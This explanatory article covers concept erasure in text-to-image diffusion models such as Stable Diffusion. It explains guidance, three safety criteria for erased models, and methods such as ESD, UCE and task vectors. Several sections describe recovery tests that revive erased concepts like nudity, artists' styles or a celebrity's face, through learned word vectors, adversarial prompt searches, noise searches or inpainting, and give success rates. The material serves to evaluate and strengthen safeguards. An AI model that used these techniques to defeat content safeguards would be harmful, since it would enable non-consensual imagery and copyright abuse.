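# Unconditional concept erasure and the limits of conditional filters

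## How text-to-image models use a prompt, and what erasing a concept means

Concept erasure means changing a trained generative model so that it no longer produces a chosen concept, such as a living painter's style or a real person's face. Most of the research concerns text-to-image models, which turn a written description, called the prompt, into a picture. Interest grew from 2023, after the release of Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model whose weights anyone can download. Weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how a network behaves.

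Conditional erasure suppresses a concept for a chosen set of prompts, while unconditional erasure aims to remove the model's ability to produce the concept whatever the input. *Robust Concept Erasure Using Task Vectors* (Pham, Marshall and colleagues, 2024) sets the unconditional goal for text-to-image models. The two kinds of erasure can look identical to a user, since neither model produces a Van Gogh when given the prompt "Van Gogh". Seeing where they differ requires knowing how such a model makes a picture and when it uses the prompt.

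### From noise to an image

Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, showed that models of this kind can produce high-quality images, and their recipe is still the easiest to follow. Training takes a real image x₀ and mixes it with random noise ε:

xₜ = √aₜ · x₀ + √(1 − aₜ) · ε

The step number t runs from 1 to 1,000 in their experiments. As t grows, aₜ shrinks from nearly one to nearly zero, so x₁ is almost the original image and x₁₀₀₀ is almost pure noise. The network receives xₜ and t and estimates the noise ε. This estimate is called the noise prediction, and training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the squared difference between it and ε.

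Generation runs the steps backwards. A sampler, the small program that drives the network, starts from pure noise, has the network predict the noise, removes a little of it, adds some fresh noise and repeats until an image is left. The model does not look anything up while doing this. It can memorise individual training images, but a concept such as "church" is a tendency, spread over many weights, for the noise predictions to make half-formed images more like churches, so it cannot be deleted like a file.

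Stable Diffusion does all this on a compressed version of the image, a design that comes from *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021). A separate network shrinks each training image to a smaller grid of numbers, the diffusion model works on that grid, and a decoder expands the finished grid into pixels. This takes much less computation and leaves the logic of the steps unchanged.

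### How the prompt gets in

A text encoder first turns the prompt into a prompt embedding, which has one vector (a list of numbers) for each word or piece of a word. Stable Diffusion uses the text encoder from CLIP, a pair of networks trained to give matching images and captions similar vectors. According to *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), the encoder has about 123 million parameters, while the U-Net, the network that predicts noise, has about 860 million.

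The U-Net reads the embedding through layers of cross-attention. In each such layer, every location in the half-formed image produces a vector called a query, and every word vector produces a key and a value. The layer compares each query with all the keys, converts the matches into weights that sum to one, and gives the location the correspondingly weighted mix of values. In the notation of Rombach and colleagues:

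Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) · V

Here Q comes from the image, K and V come from the prompt embedding, and d is the length of the vectors being compared. So a location where an ear is forming may draw heavily on the word "dog" and very little on "beach".

The text reaches the U-Net only through the matrices that produce K and V. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, call the cross-attention parameters a "gateway to the prompt". They compared two similar pictures of cars, only one of which was made from a prompt containing the word "car". Cross-attention contributed to the features of the car when the word was in the prompt, while self-attention, in which image locations exchange information with each other, contributed in both cases. One pair of pictures is only an illustration, but it suggests that some of what the model has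 learned about cars is stored outside the cross-attention parameters, where editing those parameters would not change it.

According to *TIDE* (2026), most current systems, including Stable Diffusion 3, FLUX.1 and Qwen-Image, put text and image vectors into one sequence and run attention over all of it. The survey *Erasing Concepts, Steering Generations* (Xie, Liu and Zhang, 2025) describes Flux as attention-free, which seems to be a mistake. These models do use attention, but they have no separate cross-attention layer. Text and image now influence each other in both directions, so it is harder to isolate the part of the model through which the prompt affects the image. Much of the evidence on erasure still comes from the older design with separate cross-attention layers. *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (October 2026), for example, runs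 its main experiments on Stable Diffusion 1.4.

### The empty prompt and guidance

The same network also learns to generate images without text. *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (Ho and Salimans, 2022) proposed randomly replacing the condition with a blank during training. The developers of Stable Diffusion 1.4 dropped the text 10 per cent of the time, according to the model's description on Hugging Face, a site that hosts models. In those cases the network must predict the noise in an image with no hint of what the image shows, so it has to learn what images in general look like, including images of any concept the owner may later want to erase.

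The point of this training is a technique called guidance. At each step the sampler obtains two noise predictions, one under the prompt c and one under the empty prompt ∅, and combines them:

ε̃(xₜ, c) = ε(xₜ, ∅) + γ · [ε(xₜ, c) − ε(xₜ, ∅)]

The combined prediction is the empty-prompt prediction plus a scale γ times the difference that the prompt makes.

The formula comes out of Bayes' rule, and Fu and Wang (2026), in *A Tutorial on Diffusion Theory*, set out the steps. Write p(x) for how likely an image is at all, p(c | x) for how well the prompt fits the image, and p(x | c) for how likely the image is given the prompt. Then

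p(x | c) = p(x) · p(c | x) / p(c)

Take logarithms, and then the gradient with respect to x, meaning the direction of change in the image that raises each quantity fastest. Since p(c) does not depend on the image, it disappears:

∇ log p(x | c) = ∇ log p(x) + ∇ log p(c | x)

The gradient towards good images for the prompt, ∇ log p(x | c), is therefore the sum of ∇ log p(x), which points towards plausible images of any kind, and ∇ log p(c | x), which points towards images that fit the text. A noise prediction estimates such a gradient up to a known factor, which is negative because removing noise moves the image towards higher probability. The prompted prediction corresponds to ∇ log p(x | c) and the empty-prompt prediction to ∇ log p(x), so their difference corresponds to ∇ log p(c | x). Multiplying ∇ log p(c | x) by γ in the sum and converting back to noise predictions gives the guidance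 formula, which in effect steers generation towards a distribution of images proportional to p(x) · p(c | x)^γ.

At γ = 0 the prompt has no effect, and at γ = 1 the sampler uses the plain prompted prediction. Larger values strengthen the prompt's influence, which usually makes images match the text more closely but vary less. Ho and Salimans write the formula with w = γ − 1, which can cause confusion when comparing papers. Experiments with Stable Diffusion often use γ = 7.5, so the sampler takes 7.5 times the prompted prediction and subtracts 6.5 times the empty-prompt one. The derivation would be exact if the probabilities were exact, but Ho and Salimans caution that the difference between two outputs of a real network is not in general the gradient of any classifier. The formula is therefore better treated as a well-motivated heuristic than as an exact result for Stable Diffusion.

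An edit can change one of the formula's two parts without changing the other. Suppose an edit makes the prediction under "Van Gogh" identical to the prediction under the empty prompt. The bracket is then zero, so the name has no effect at any scale. But ε(xₜ, ∅) has not changed, so paintings in that style are exactly as probable under p(x) as before. Making them less probable requires changing what the network predicts under the empty prompt.

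### What a concept is, and why owners want to erase one

In concept erasure, a concept is an object, style, person or kind of content that a classifier or a human judge can recognise in an output. Xie and colleagues use the word more broadly, to include abstract notions such as "freedom". The narrower sense is useful because people can check whether the concept has been erased, whereas it is unclear how they would test for the absence of freedom.

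Pham and colleagues name fake images of real people, copyrighted material and sexually explicit content as the usual worries. Artists' styles have drawn particular attention because Stable Diffusion users found that adding "in the style of" and a name was often enough to imitate a working artist, and several artists sued the model's makers. Gandikota and colleagues studied five such contemporary artists and artistic topics. They did not see the model copy specific works, but it had learned their styles, which no single training image accounts for.

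One way to erase a concept is to remove the offending images from the training data and train the model again. Stable Diffusion 2.0 tried this. According to Gandikota and colleagues, training took 150,000 GPU-hours on a filtered version of a collection of five billion images, and users complained that the output was worse. The filtering also only partly worked. On a benchmark of 4,703 prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images, a nudity detector flagged 796 images from version 1.4 and 417 from version 2.0. Reducing the number by nearly half is a small improvement for the effort of a full retraining. If the model's owner received a complaint or faced a new law after training had finished, they would have to retrain it again.

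Machine unlearning, a related field, studies how to remove the influence of particular training records, for instance when a person asks a company to delete their data. Concept erasure usually has no list of records to remove, because the concept may come from a large and unknown part of the data.

### Prompt, weights and output

Short of retraining the model, an owner can block a concept at the prompt, in the weights or at the output. A prompt filter refuses or rewrites a request before it reaches the model. An output filter runs a classifier on the finished image and withholds the image if the concept appears. The first version of Stable Diffusion came with an output filter, but the code was public, so users could switch it off. Methods that leave the weights alone and steer the sampler away from a concept during generation have much the same weakness, because whoever runs the model also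 runs the sampler. These safeguards are considerably more effective on a hosted service, where the company controls the whole process.

Most erasure research focuses on editing the model's weights because every copy of the model then includes the edit. The edit may change the text encoder, the cross-attention layers or the rest of the U-Net. Later recovery tests showed that Gandikota and colleagues went too far in arguing that such an edit, unlike a filter, "cannot be circumvented even if a user has access to model weights". Editing the weights also does not by itself make an erasure unconditional, because a change to the text encoder, or to the matrices that produce K and V, is permanent but affects only how the model processes text.

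### How researchers measure erasure

The most direct measure is classifier accuracy, which is how often a trained classifier finds the concept in images generated from prompts that name it. The result depends a good deal on the choice of detector. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) counts an artist's style as present if the artist is among the classifier's top ten guesses, but counts a church only if it is the top guess. It counts nudity when a detector's score for any exposed body part exceeds 0.45, and for some other objects it uses a vision-language model's answer to a yes-or-no question about the image. Measures with similar names can also run in opposite directions. The paper's "erasure rate" is the share of images without the concept, so higher is better for the erased concept, while the "erasure success rate" that Xie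 and colleagues define is the share of images that still show it, so lower is better.

The CLIP score measures how well an image matches a text. CLIP turns each into a vector, and the score is the cosine of the angle between them, which papers often multiply by 100. A low score against the concept's name suggests that the concept is absent, and a high score on unrelated prompts suggests that the model still follows them. However, the scale has no natural zero, and the score can disagree with a classifier. In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) tested seven edited versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 on ten objects and three art styles. The unedited model scored only about 30 out of 100 against the concept's name, although the classifier recognised the concept in 78 per cent of its images. Under ordinary prompts, the edited version with the highest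 CLIP score, 24.3, had the second-lowest classifier result of the seven, with the concept recognised in 0.6 per cent of its images. When the two measures conflict, the classifier is probably the better guide to whether the concept is present, because CLIP also responds to setting and mood.

FID, short for Fréchet Inception Distance, compares two collections of images and is mainly a check for collateral damage, the loss of quality on concepts that the edit should have left alone. An image-recognition network turns every picture into a vector, and the FID measures how far apart the two clouds of vectors lie:

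FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2√(Σ₁Σ₂))

The μ are the averages of the two clouds, the Σ are their covariances (how the clouds spread), and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A lower FID means the two sets of images are more alike. *ActErase* (2026) compares images generated from 30,000 everyday captions with real photographs. *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* compares the edited model's images with those of the unedited model. Both choices are reasonable, but the two papers' FIDs are not comparable because they use different reference images.

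A recovery test is a deliberate attempt to make an erased model produce the concept again, and the recovery rate is the share of attempts that succeed. Papers often call this the attack success rate, but *FlowErase-OPD* (2026) uses that name for the classifier's accuracy after the edit divided by its accuracy before, and *ActErase* uses a similar ratio for objects. Such a ratio corrects for a classifier that misses the concept even in the intact model's images, but it can be low simply because the edited model doesn't produce the concept when asked for it plainly.

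When an edited model stops producing a concept on request, the edit may have blocked only some of the prompts that lead to it, or it may have removed the concept so that no input of any kind will bring it back. Plain requests for the concept do little to show which has happened. Lu and colleagues point out that a diffusion model also returns a coherent picture when the prompt is a meaningless string of letters, so a coherent picture without the concept doesn't prove that the model has lost it.

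## Three safety criteria: marginal, conditional and unconditional

Pham and colleagues define three numerical criteria to distinguish blocking some prompts from removing a concept. They call an output "unsafe" if it shows what the owner wants to erase, whether that is nudity or Van Gogh's style. G is the model, p is a prompt and U is the set of unsafe outputs. Because the starting noise is random, the same prompt can give an unsafe image on one run and a harmless one on the next. The risk of prompt p, written P(G(p) ∈ U), is the share of runs that produce an unsafe image. The criteria differ in how they combine the risks of many prompts.

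### The definitions

Marginal safety is the chance of an unsafe output over the prompts that people send:

S(marginal) = P(G(p) ∈ U), with p drawn from D

The marginal criterion is the probability that the model produces an unsafe image, averaged over D, the mix of prompts that reaches it. A company with a hosted service would probably care about this number most, since it gives the expected number of unsafe images per million requests. But Pham and colleagues call it impractical. The model's owner may not know D, and D can change after the edit, because people who want the concept will look for prompts that still work and use them more.

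Conditional safety is the highest risk on a fixed list of prompts C:

S(conditional) = max P(G(p) ∈ U) over all p in C

The list C holds a few prompts the user knows are related to the concept, often just its name. According to Pham and colleagues, most erasure methods optimise this criterion. It is easy to measure, but it gives no guarantee for prompts outside C. Despite their names, marginal and conditional safety both measure danger, so lower values are safer.

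Unconditional safety replaces the list with a limit on how complex the input may be:

L(unconditional) = the smallest L for which max P(G(p) ∈ U) over all p in D_L exceeds ε

D_L is the set of inputs of complexity L, for example all prompts of up to L tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word), and ε is a threshold that the tester picks. A larger number is safer. A value of 20 would mean that no prompt shorter than 20 tokens produces the concept with a probability above ε. Pham and colleagues write "at least ε" in their prose and "greater than ε" in their equation. The difference matters only in edge cases such as ε = 0, where every prompt satisfies "at least".

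L is limited because a long enough prompt may always draw out an unwanted output. Pham and colleagues base this conjecture on a theorem about language models. If it is right, every model would fail a criterion that covered prompts of any length. They also discuss absolute safety (making unsafe output impossible) and model innocence (behaving like a model that never saw the concept), but adopt neither.

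### A worked example

Take an edited model with three kinds of traffic. The numbers are invented.

| Prompt | Share of traffic | Risk | Contribution to marginal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The concept's name | 1% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Ordinary prompts | 98.9% | 0% | 0% |
| A rare string | 0.1% | 90% | 0.09% |

The marginal risk is the sum of the last column, 0.1 per cent. If C contains only the concept's name, the conditional risk is 1 per cent. The worst case over all prompts is 90 per cent. An owner who checked only the name would miss the source of 90 per cent of the unsafe images.

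Now suppose someone posts the rare string on a forum and its share of traffic rises to 5 per cent, displacing ordinary prompts. The marginal risk rises to 4.51 per cent, about 45 times what it was, although the model has not changed. The conditional risk is still 1 per cent.

To calculate the unconditional number, L, suppose the name takes two tokens and the string takes six. With ε at 5 per cent, L is 6, because the string is the simplest input whose risk exceeds the threshold. With ε at 0.5 per cent, L falls to 2, because the risk from the name alone exceeds the threshold.

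### What sampling can establish

A tester can estimate marginal safety by drawing prompts from the logs and counting the unsafe images, but the sample may miss rare prompts. A tester who draws 1,000 prompts from the traffic in the table and generates one image for each has a 37 per cent chance of seeing no unsafe images.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, studied the same difficulty in language models, where a test may use a thousand queries and the deployed model may receive billions. They separate the worst-query risk, which is the highest risk among n sampled queries, from the behaviour frequency, which is the share of queries whose risk exceeds a threshold. They also define an aggregate risk, the chance that at least one of n queries produces the behaviour:

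aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂) … (1 − rₙ)

Here rᵢ is the risk of query i. Low risks add up quickly. In the worked example, a single request by name has a 1 per cent risk, but 500 such requests have a 99.3 per cent chance of producing at least one unsafe image.

Jones and colleagues found that the highest risks grow in a regular way with the number of queries. They fitted a curve to the ten riskiest queries in a small test and extended it. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86 per cent of their misuse cases. The method corrects for the small size of a test, but it assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, so it does not help when users search for the rare string.

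Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, address this second problem, that a shift in the inputs can make a very rare output much more common. Using small language models, they compared ways to estimate probabilities too small to measure by random sampling. Searching for inputs that produce the output worked better than extrapolating from the model's internal numbers, and both beat plain sampling. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) addresses the same task for probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, a range in which plain sampling is infeasible, so plain sampling can't verify even the marginal criterion when the tolerable risk is that small.

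### Three meanings of "unconditional"

Researchers use the word "unconditional" for at least three properties, and an edited model can have one without the others.

"Unconditional" can describe how an edit is computed. Pham and colleagues' task-vector method fine-tunes the model on images of the concept with an empty caption, then subtracts the resulting change from the weights. This edit is prompt-free because its calculation uses no prompt. "Unconditional" can also describe worst-case safety, meaning a low risk for every input up to some bound, which L measures. It can also mean that images of the concept have become unlikely when the model generates without text, because researchers call the noise prediction under the empty prompt the unconditional prediction.

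A prompt-free edit does not guarantee worst-case safety. Lu and colleagues tested seven edited models, one of which used a task vector. When the prompt named the erased concept, the classifier found it in 2.2 per cent of that model's images. The figure rose to 6.2 per cent when a recovery test searched for a new word vector and to 10.3 per cent when another test searched for adversarial prompts. When the researchers asked the model to fill in a masked part of an image, the classifier found the concept in 66.8 per cent of the results, compared with 77.7 per cent for the unedited model.

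The last figure probably overstates what the model retained, because the classifier looked at the whole image, including the part the researchers supplied. All seven edited models scored between 61.7 and 69.1 per cent. The CLIP score for the filled area alone is better evidence. It was 25.9 for the task-vector model, 29.5 for the unedited one and 22.7 for the best of the edited models. Lu and colleagues also show the task-vector model completing a recognisable *Starry Night*. The edit seems to have weakened the concept without removing it, and a test with prompts alone would probably have overstated its effect.

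In their own supplementary tests, Pham and colleagues compared the task-vector edit with ESD, the fine-tuning method from *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, which trains the model against the concept's name. The figures are the share of images in which a classifier found the object:

| | Named in the prompt | After a search for a new word vector |
|---|---|---|
| Task vector, average of ten objects | 10.8% | 0.2% |
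| ESD, average of ten objects | 0.2% | 60.1% |
| Task vector, French horn | 26.1% | 0.0% |
| ESD, French horn | 0.0% | 81.6% |

ESD does much better on conditional safety when C is the concept's name, but the task vector does better on the worst input that anyone tried. The table also shows that a search can greatly underestimate the worst case. For the task-vector model, the search was less effective at producing the concept than simply typing its name.

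Worst-case safety over prompts also differs from removing the model's ability to make the image without text. *VisualErase* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of Stable Diffusion 1.4 from which Taylor Swift had been erased with STEREO, a method that repeatedly searches for inputs that revive the concept and trains against them. The recovery rate was 0 per cent in six tests that varied the prompt or its embedding, but 94 per cent in a text-free test. The opposite pattern also occurs, though more weakly. When the same researchers erased Van Gogh's style by changing only the self-attention layers, the text-free test recovered nothing, but a prompt search succeeded in 3 of 50 cases.

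A text-free test searches for starting noise that leads to the target, so the 94 per cent is not the chance that a random start will produce the singer's face. *TINA+* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which introduced the test, found that an unrestricted search of this kind could make even a randomly initialised network, which has learned nothing about anyone, reproduce a picture of the target. It therefore penalises generation paths that depart too far from those that diffusion normally follows, which makes a success more informative. A success still shows only that the model can reach the image from some starting point.

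*Memories of Forgotten Concepts* (Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues, 2024) also tried to measure likelihood. It counts a concept as forgotten if the model can no longer produce it "with a reasonable likelihood", and it tested whether the starting noise that recreates an image of an erased concept looks like ordinary random noise. Across nine erasure methods, it mostly did. But the model was given the images' captions during the main tests, so the results do not directly concern the empty prompt. The measure is also limited because the likelihood of a noise vector under the standard normal distribution depends only on the vector's length, and a vector of ordinary length can still belong to a very small set of starting points that lead to the concept.

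### Why a low overall risk does not protect rare prompts

It would be convenient if making a concept unlikely under the empty prompt made it unlikely under every other prompt too. Probability theory does give a connection, but it is weak where it matters. Write p(c) for how often prompt c occurs. In a coherent probability model, the distribution of images without a prompt is the weighted sum of the distributions with prompts:

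p(x) = Σ p(x | c) · p(c)

*Logical Guidance for the Exact Composition of Diffusion Models* (2026) uses this identity to work out an empty-prompt prediction for models that never learned one. Add up both sides over all unsafe images, and write R for the overall risk and R(c) for the risk under prompt c:

R = Σ p(c) · R(c)

No term in the sum is negative, so no single term can exceed the total. That gives p(c) · R(c) ≤ R, and therefore

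R(c) ≤ R / p(c)

In the worked example, R is 0.1 per cent. The concept's name makes up 1 per cent of the traffic, so the bound on its risk is 10 per cent, while its true risk is 1 per cent. The rare string makes up 0.1 per cent of the traffic, so the bound on its risk is 100 per cent. The bound is uninformative for this string and for any other prompt that occurs no more often than unsafe images do. To guarantee a risk of at most 1 per cent for a one-in-a-billion prompt, the owner would have to reduce the overall risk to 10⁻¹¹, a hundredth of the smallest probability in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*.

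For a diffusion model, p(c) is the frequency of caption c in the training data, because the empty-prompt prediction is learned from the same training images. In a coherent model, the likelihood of a concept under the empty prompt is therefore its marginal risk when prompts are distributed like the training captions. It has the same weakness as any other marginal risk, because an adversary's prompt need not resemble any caption.

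The reverse inference is valid. If every prompt has a risk below ε, then R, an average of those risks, is below ε too. For a specific concept, this bound may mean little, because an unedited model that receives no prompt probably draws any particular celebrity very rarely and could already meet a threshold of 1 per cent. A tester would have to compare the rate before and after the edit to measure its effect.

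### Prompted and empty-prompt predictions need not agree

The bound R(c) ≤ R / p(c) assumes a coherent model, and an edited network may not be one. Taking the gradient of the logarithm of the weighted sum shows what coherence requires:

∇ log p(x) = Σ p(c | x) · ∇ log p(x | c)

The direction towards plausible images in general must be an average of the directions for each prompt, weighted by how well each prompt fits the image. *No Training, No Problem* (2024) proves this as a lemma, and the requirement applies at every noise level. An edit that changes only the noise prediction under "Van Gogh" violates this requirement. When a half-formed image looks like a Van Gogh, that prompt has a large weight, so the edit changes the average. The empty-prompt prediction should change with it, but stays the same in the edited network.

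Training tends to make the network's conditional and unconditional predictions roughly consistent, because it fits both to the same data. A later edit need not preserve that consistency. Ho and Salimans caution that the difference between two noise predictions may not be the gradient of any classifier. Similarly, each prediction alone may not be the gradient of any log density, so even before an edit there may, strictly speaking, be no single p(x) behind the network.

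In practice, too, a model's unconditional predictions can get worse while its conditional predictions remain useful. In *Unconditional Priors Matter! Improving Conditional Generation of Fine-Tuned Diffusion Models*, Phunyaphibarn, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied models that other researchers had fine-tuned for new tasks, such as showing an object from a new angle. Without a condition, these models produced poor images that lacked detail, although they still did their tasks. Results improved when Phunyaphibarn and colleagues kept the fine-tuned model's conditional prediction but took the empty-prompt prediction from another model. For Versatile Diffusion, which makes variations of an image, the FID fell from 8.38 to 6.29, even though the replacement came from a model with a different architecture. If the empty-prompt prediction can come from another network, then changing it in one network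 is not a reliable way to control the prompted prediction.

Guidance adds a further complication. The distribution at which guided sampling aims can also take the form

p(x)^(1 − γ) · p(x | c)^γ

With γ = 7.5, the exponent on p(x) is −6.5, so lowering p(x) for images of the concept without changing p(x | c) makes those images more likely under guidance. For example, a prompt might be unrelated to the concept, so that 1 in 100 images contains the concept with or without the prompt. If an edit halves that share under the empty prompt only, and affects all images of the concept equally, the formula gives a share of about 49 per cent under the guided prompt.

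Real models will not follow this calculation closely, partly because an edit to shared weights usually changes the prompted prediction too. But an edit that lowers the concept's likelihood only under the empty prompt could plausibly make the problem worse, so it makes sense to test the model with ordinary prompts and guidance switched on.

### Problems with the unconditional criterion

L is the only one of the three criteria that covers prompts nobody has thought of. Its weakest point is the idea of complexity. Pham and colleagues suggest measuring complexity by length for text prompts and by resolution for prompt embeddings, meaning how finely the tester specifies each number in the embedding. In an experiment with a small model that draws digits, they laid a grid over the embeddings, with L equally spaced values for each number.

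Measuring an input's complexity by length or by resolution can lead to opposite conclusions. When a recovery test learns a new word vector for "French horn", the vector takes the place of a single token, so by length it is at least as simple as the name. By resolution it is very complex, because it consists of hundreds of precise numbers. At ε = 5 per cent, the task-vector model fails on the two-word name, whereas ESD fails only on the learned vector. ESD therefore looks no better than the task vector by length, but may look much better by resolution. A tester who admits only real words would exclude the learned vector.

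A finer grid can miss a dangerous point that a coarser one contains. For example, five equally spaced values from −1 to 1 include zero, but six do not. Neither grid covers the space between its points, so a clean result extends to nearby embeddings only if the risk changes smoothly, and nobody has shown that it does in large models.

A prompt's length also doesn't indicate how hard it is to find. A user can write a long paragraph describing swirling skies and thick brushstrokes without any special skill, while a three-token string of nonsense may take hours of computation to discover. In *What's the Magic Word?*, Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) searched for prompts of at most ten tokens that would make a language model output a chosen token next. For the 75 tokens that were already most likely, they succeeded at least 85 per cent of the time. Some of the least likely tokens became the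 most likely after a prompt of four tokens or fewer. They conclude that an output's low initial likelihood does not guarantee that no prompt can produce it. The experiment tested single tokens in language models of 2023, so the result does not carry over directly to images, but it is a reason to doubt that a limit of ten or twenty tokens excludes most of the dangerous prompts.

An input can also be so detailed that it supplies some of the content the model seems to produce. *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) deals with a similar problem for text. It finds the shortest prompt that makes a language model output a given passage exactly, then compares its length with the passage's. A prompt much shorter than the passage is evidence that the model had memorised it, while a prompt of equal length may just contain the text. A similar correction would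 make sense for erasure, because if someone has to specify an embedding to many decimal places before a face appears, some of the information about the face may come from the embedding.

Lowering the threshold ε from 5 to 0.5 per cent cut L from 6 to 2 in the worked example. The ranking of the two models for "French horn" also depends on ε. At ε = 50 per cent, the task vector passes both tests and ESD fails one. A low threshold is safer in principle but needs more images per prompt. If none of 50 test images contains the concept, the true rate could still be almost 6 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level. Confirming a risk below 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 images without the concept for each prompt.

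The criterion also needs a detector that can identify which outputs belong to U. In *VisualErase*, Xiang and colleagues examined all eight images that a celebrity detector had counted as successes for three prompt searches against their own edited model. They judged that none showed a recognisable Taylor Swift. They also replaced a widely used nudity detector because it often flagged censored or non-explicit images. They had an interest in these judgements, but the concern is general because L depends on the single worst prompt, and a search for it will also find prompts whose outputs the detector wrongly assigns to U.

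D_L also contains only prompts, although a diffusion model takes other inputs. The risk of a prompt is averaged over random starting noise, so a model could have an excellent L and still produce the concept from deliberately chosen noise or from part of an image. Pham and colleagues' criterion is therefore narrower than the phrase "whatever the input" suggests. It could be extended to noise and images, but that would require a way to measure their complexity as well.

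Finally, nobody can compute L for a large model. The digit model's embeddings have only eight numbers, yet a grid with six values for each already has 1,679,616 points. A single word vector in Stable Diffusion 1.4 has 768 numbers, so even two values for each would give about 10²³¹ points. Searching only real words is also impractical. CLIP's vocabulary of roughly 49,000 tokens makes about 120 trillion three-token prompts, which would take nearly four million years to try at one image per second.

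Testers can search for prompts whose risk exceeds ε, but a search can only give an upper bound on L. If it finds one with six tokens, L is at most 6. If it finds none, L may be large, or the search may have missed one, as happened when the plain name "French horn" outperformed a learned word vector.

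## Edits tied to a prompt, and why they act like filters

Even when L is unavailable, how an edit was made gives some indication of which inputs it covers. Most erasure methods start from the concept's name. ESD (Erased Stable Diffusion) is the clearest case, because Gandikota and colleagues derived it from an aim that covers every image the model can make, then trained the model on a single prompt.

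### How ESD works

The aim is to make an image less likely the more clearly it shows the concept c:

p′(x) ∝ p(x) / p(c | x)^η

Here p is the original model's distribution of images, p′ is the distribution the edit should produce, and η sets the strength. Suppose one image in 100 shows the concept, and p(c | x) is 0.9 for these images and 0.01 for all others. With η = 1, the concept's share falls from 1 per cent to about 0.011 per cent. Even a perfect version of ESD would make the concept rare but still possible, because dividing a positive probability by a positive number leaves it positive.

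Taking logarithms and then the gradient turns the division into a subtraction:

∇ log p′(x) = ∇ log p(x) − η · ∇ log p(c | x)

The last gradient is the one that guidance uses, and it corresponds to the difference between the prompted and the empty-prompt noise predictions. Substituting the original network's predictions gives a target for the edited one:

target = ε(xₜ, ∅) − η · [ε(xₜ, c) − ε(xₜ, ∅)]

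This is the guidance formula with γ = −η. It moves the prediction under the empty prompt away from the concept, whereas ordinary guidance moves it closer.

Training needs no pictures, only the concept's name. The procedure keeps one copy of the model frozen and changes another. At each step, the changing copy draws an image under the prompt c and stops partway. The frozen copy predicts the noise in this half-formed image twice, with the prompt and without it, and the two predictions give the target. Writing ε′ for the changing copy, the loss is

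‖ε′(xₜ, c) − target‖²

and 1,000 such steps complete the edit.

ESD's aim concerns all images, but its loss applies only when the prompt is c. The derivation concerns p′(x), the distribution of images without any prompt. Following it literally would mean setting ε′(xₜ, ∅) to the target and changing the predictions under other prompts to stay consistent with it. ESD instead sets ε′(xₜ, c) to the target.

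Suppose the training reaches its target exactly and leaves the empty-prompt prediction alone. Guided sampling under the concept's name then uses

ε(xₜ, ∅) − γη · [ε(xₜ, c) − ε(xₜ, ∅)]

With γ = 7.5 and η = 1, the name "Van Gogh" pushes the image away from Van Gogh's style with a strength of 7.5. This differs from removing the name's meaning from the network, because the network probably still has to compute something about the style to push away from it.

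ESD does well when the prompt names the concept. Gandikota and colleagues erased ten object classes, one per model, and a classifier's average accuracy on the erased class fell from 78.2 to 12.6 per cent. Accuracy on the other nine classes also fell, from 78.2 to 63.2 per cent. "Church" was the hardest class to erase. Its accuracy fell only from 73.8 to 54.2 per cent, because the edit sometimes removed the crosses and left the building. A larger η erases more of the target concept but also does more damage to other concepts. At η = 1 the edit removed 83 per cent of nudity cases and lowered accuracy on ordinary objects by 7 per cent, while at η = 10 it removed 92 per cent and lowered accuracy by 34 per cent.

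### What the "u" in ESD-u means

The method comes in two variants. ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers, where the prompt enters the U-Net. ESD-u changes only the other layers, which Gandikota and colleagues call "unconditional layers" because they do not read the text directly. The "u" therefore names the part of the network that the edit changes. Both variants use the same loss, at the same prompt, so ESD-u is not unconditional erasure in the sense of covering every input. (The literature is not always careful here. A later paper from the same group describes ESD-u as changing only the cross-attention layers, which seems to be a slip.)

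The choice of layers still matters. When Gandikota and colleagues erased Van Gogh with ESD-x, his style disappeared mainly when the prompt contained his name, and other artists' styles hardly changed. ESD-u also removed aspects of his style from pictures in other artists' styles. They recommend ESD-x for artists and ESD-u for nudity, which often appears when the prompt doesn't mention it. On benchmark prompts that tend to produce sexual content, a pair of classifiers flagged 35 per cent of the unedited model's images as inappropriate. At η = 3, the figure was 23 per cent for ESD-x and 12 per cent for ESD-u.

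Even ESD-x somewhat affects prompts beyond the words it trains on. Gandikota and colleagues applied it to five paraphrases of "Eiffel Tower", such as "A famous landmark of Paris", and asked for the tower by name. The unedited model drew it in 79 of 100 images and the edited models in 38 on average. They conclude that the method responds to meaning and doesn't overfit to particular words. That seems right, although the edited models still drew the tower about half as often as the unedited one.

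### Closed-form edits and anchors

Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, dispense with training. Their method, UCE, calculates new versions of the matrices that turn the prompt embedding into keys and values. For each such matrix W, it finds the W′ that minimises

Σ ‖W′c − Wa‖² + Σ ‖W′k − Wk‖²

The first sum runs over the concepts to erase. Each has an embedding c and an anchor with embedding a, and the edit should make the network treat c as it used to treat a. The anchor is "art" for an artist's name and the empty prompt for nudity. The second sum runs over concepts k that the owner wants to keep. This is a least-squares problem, so a formula gives the answer directly and the edit takes less than a minute. The method could erase up to 100 artists at once with little loss of image quality, but at 500 the FID rose from about 15 to 72.

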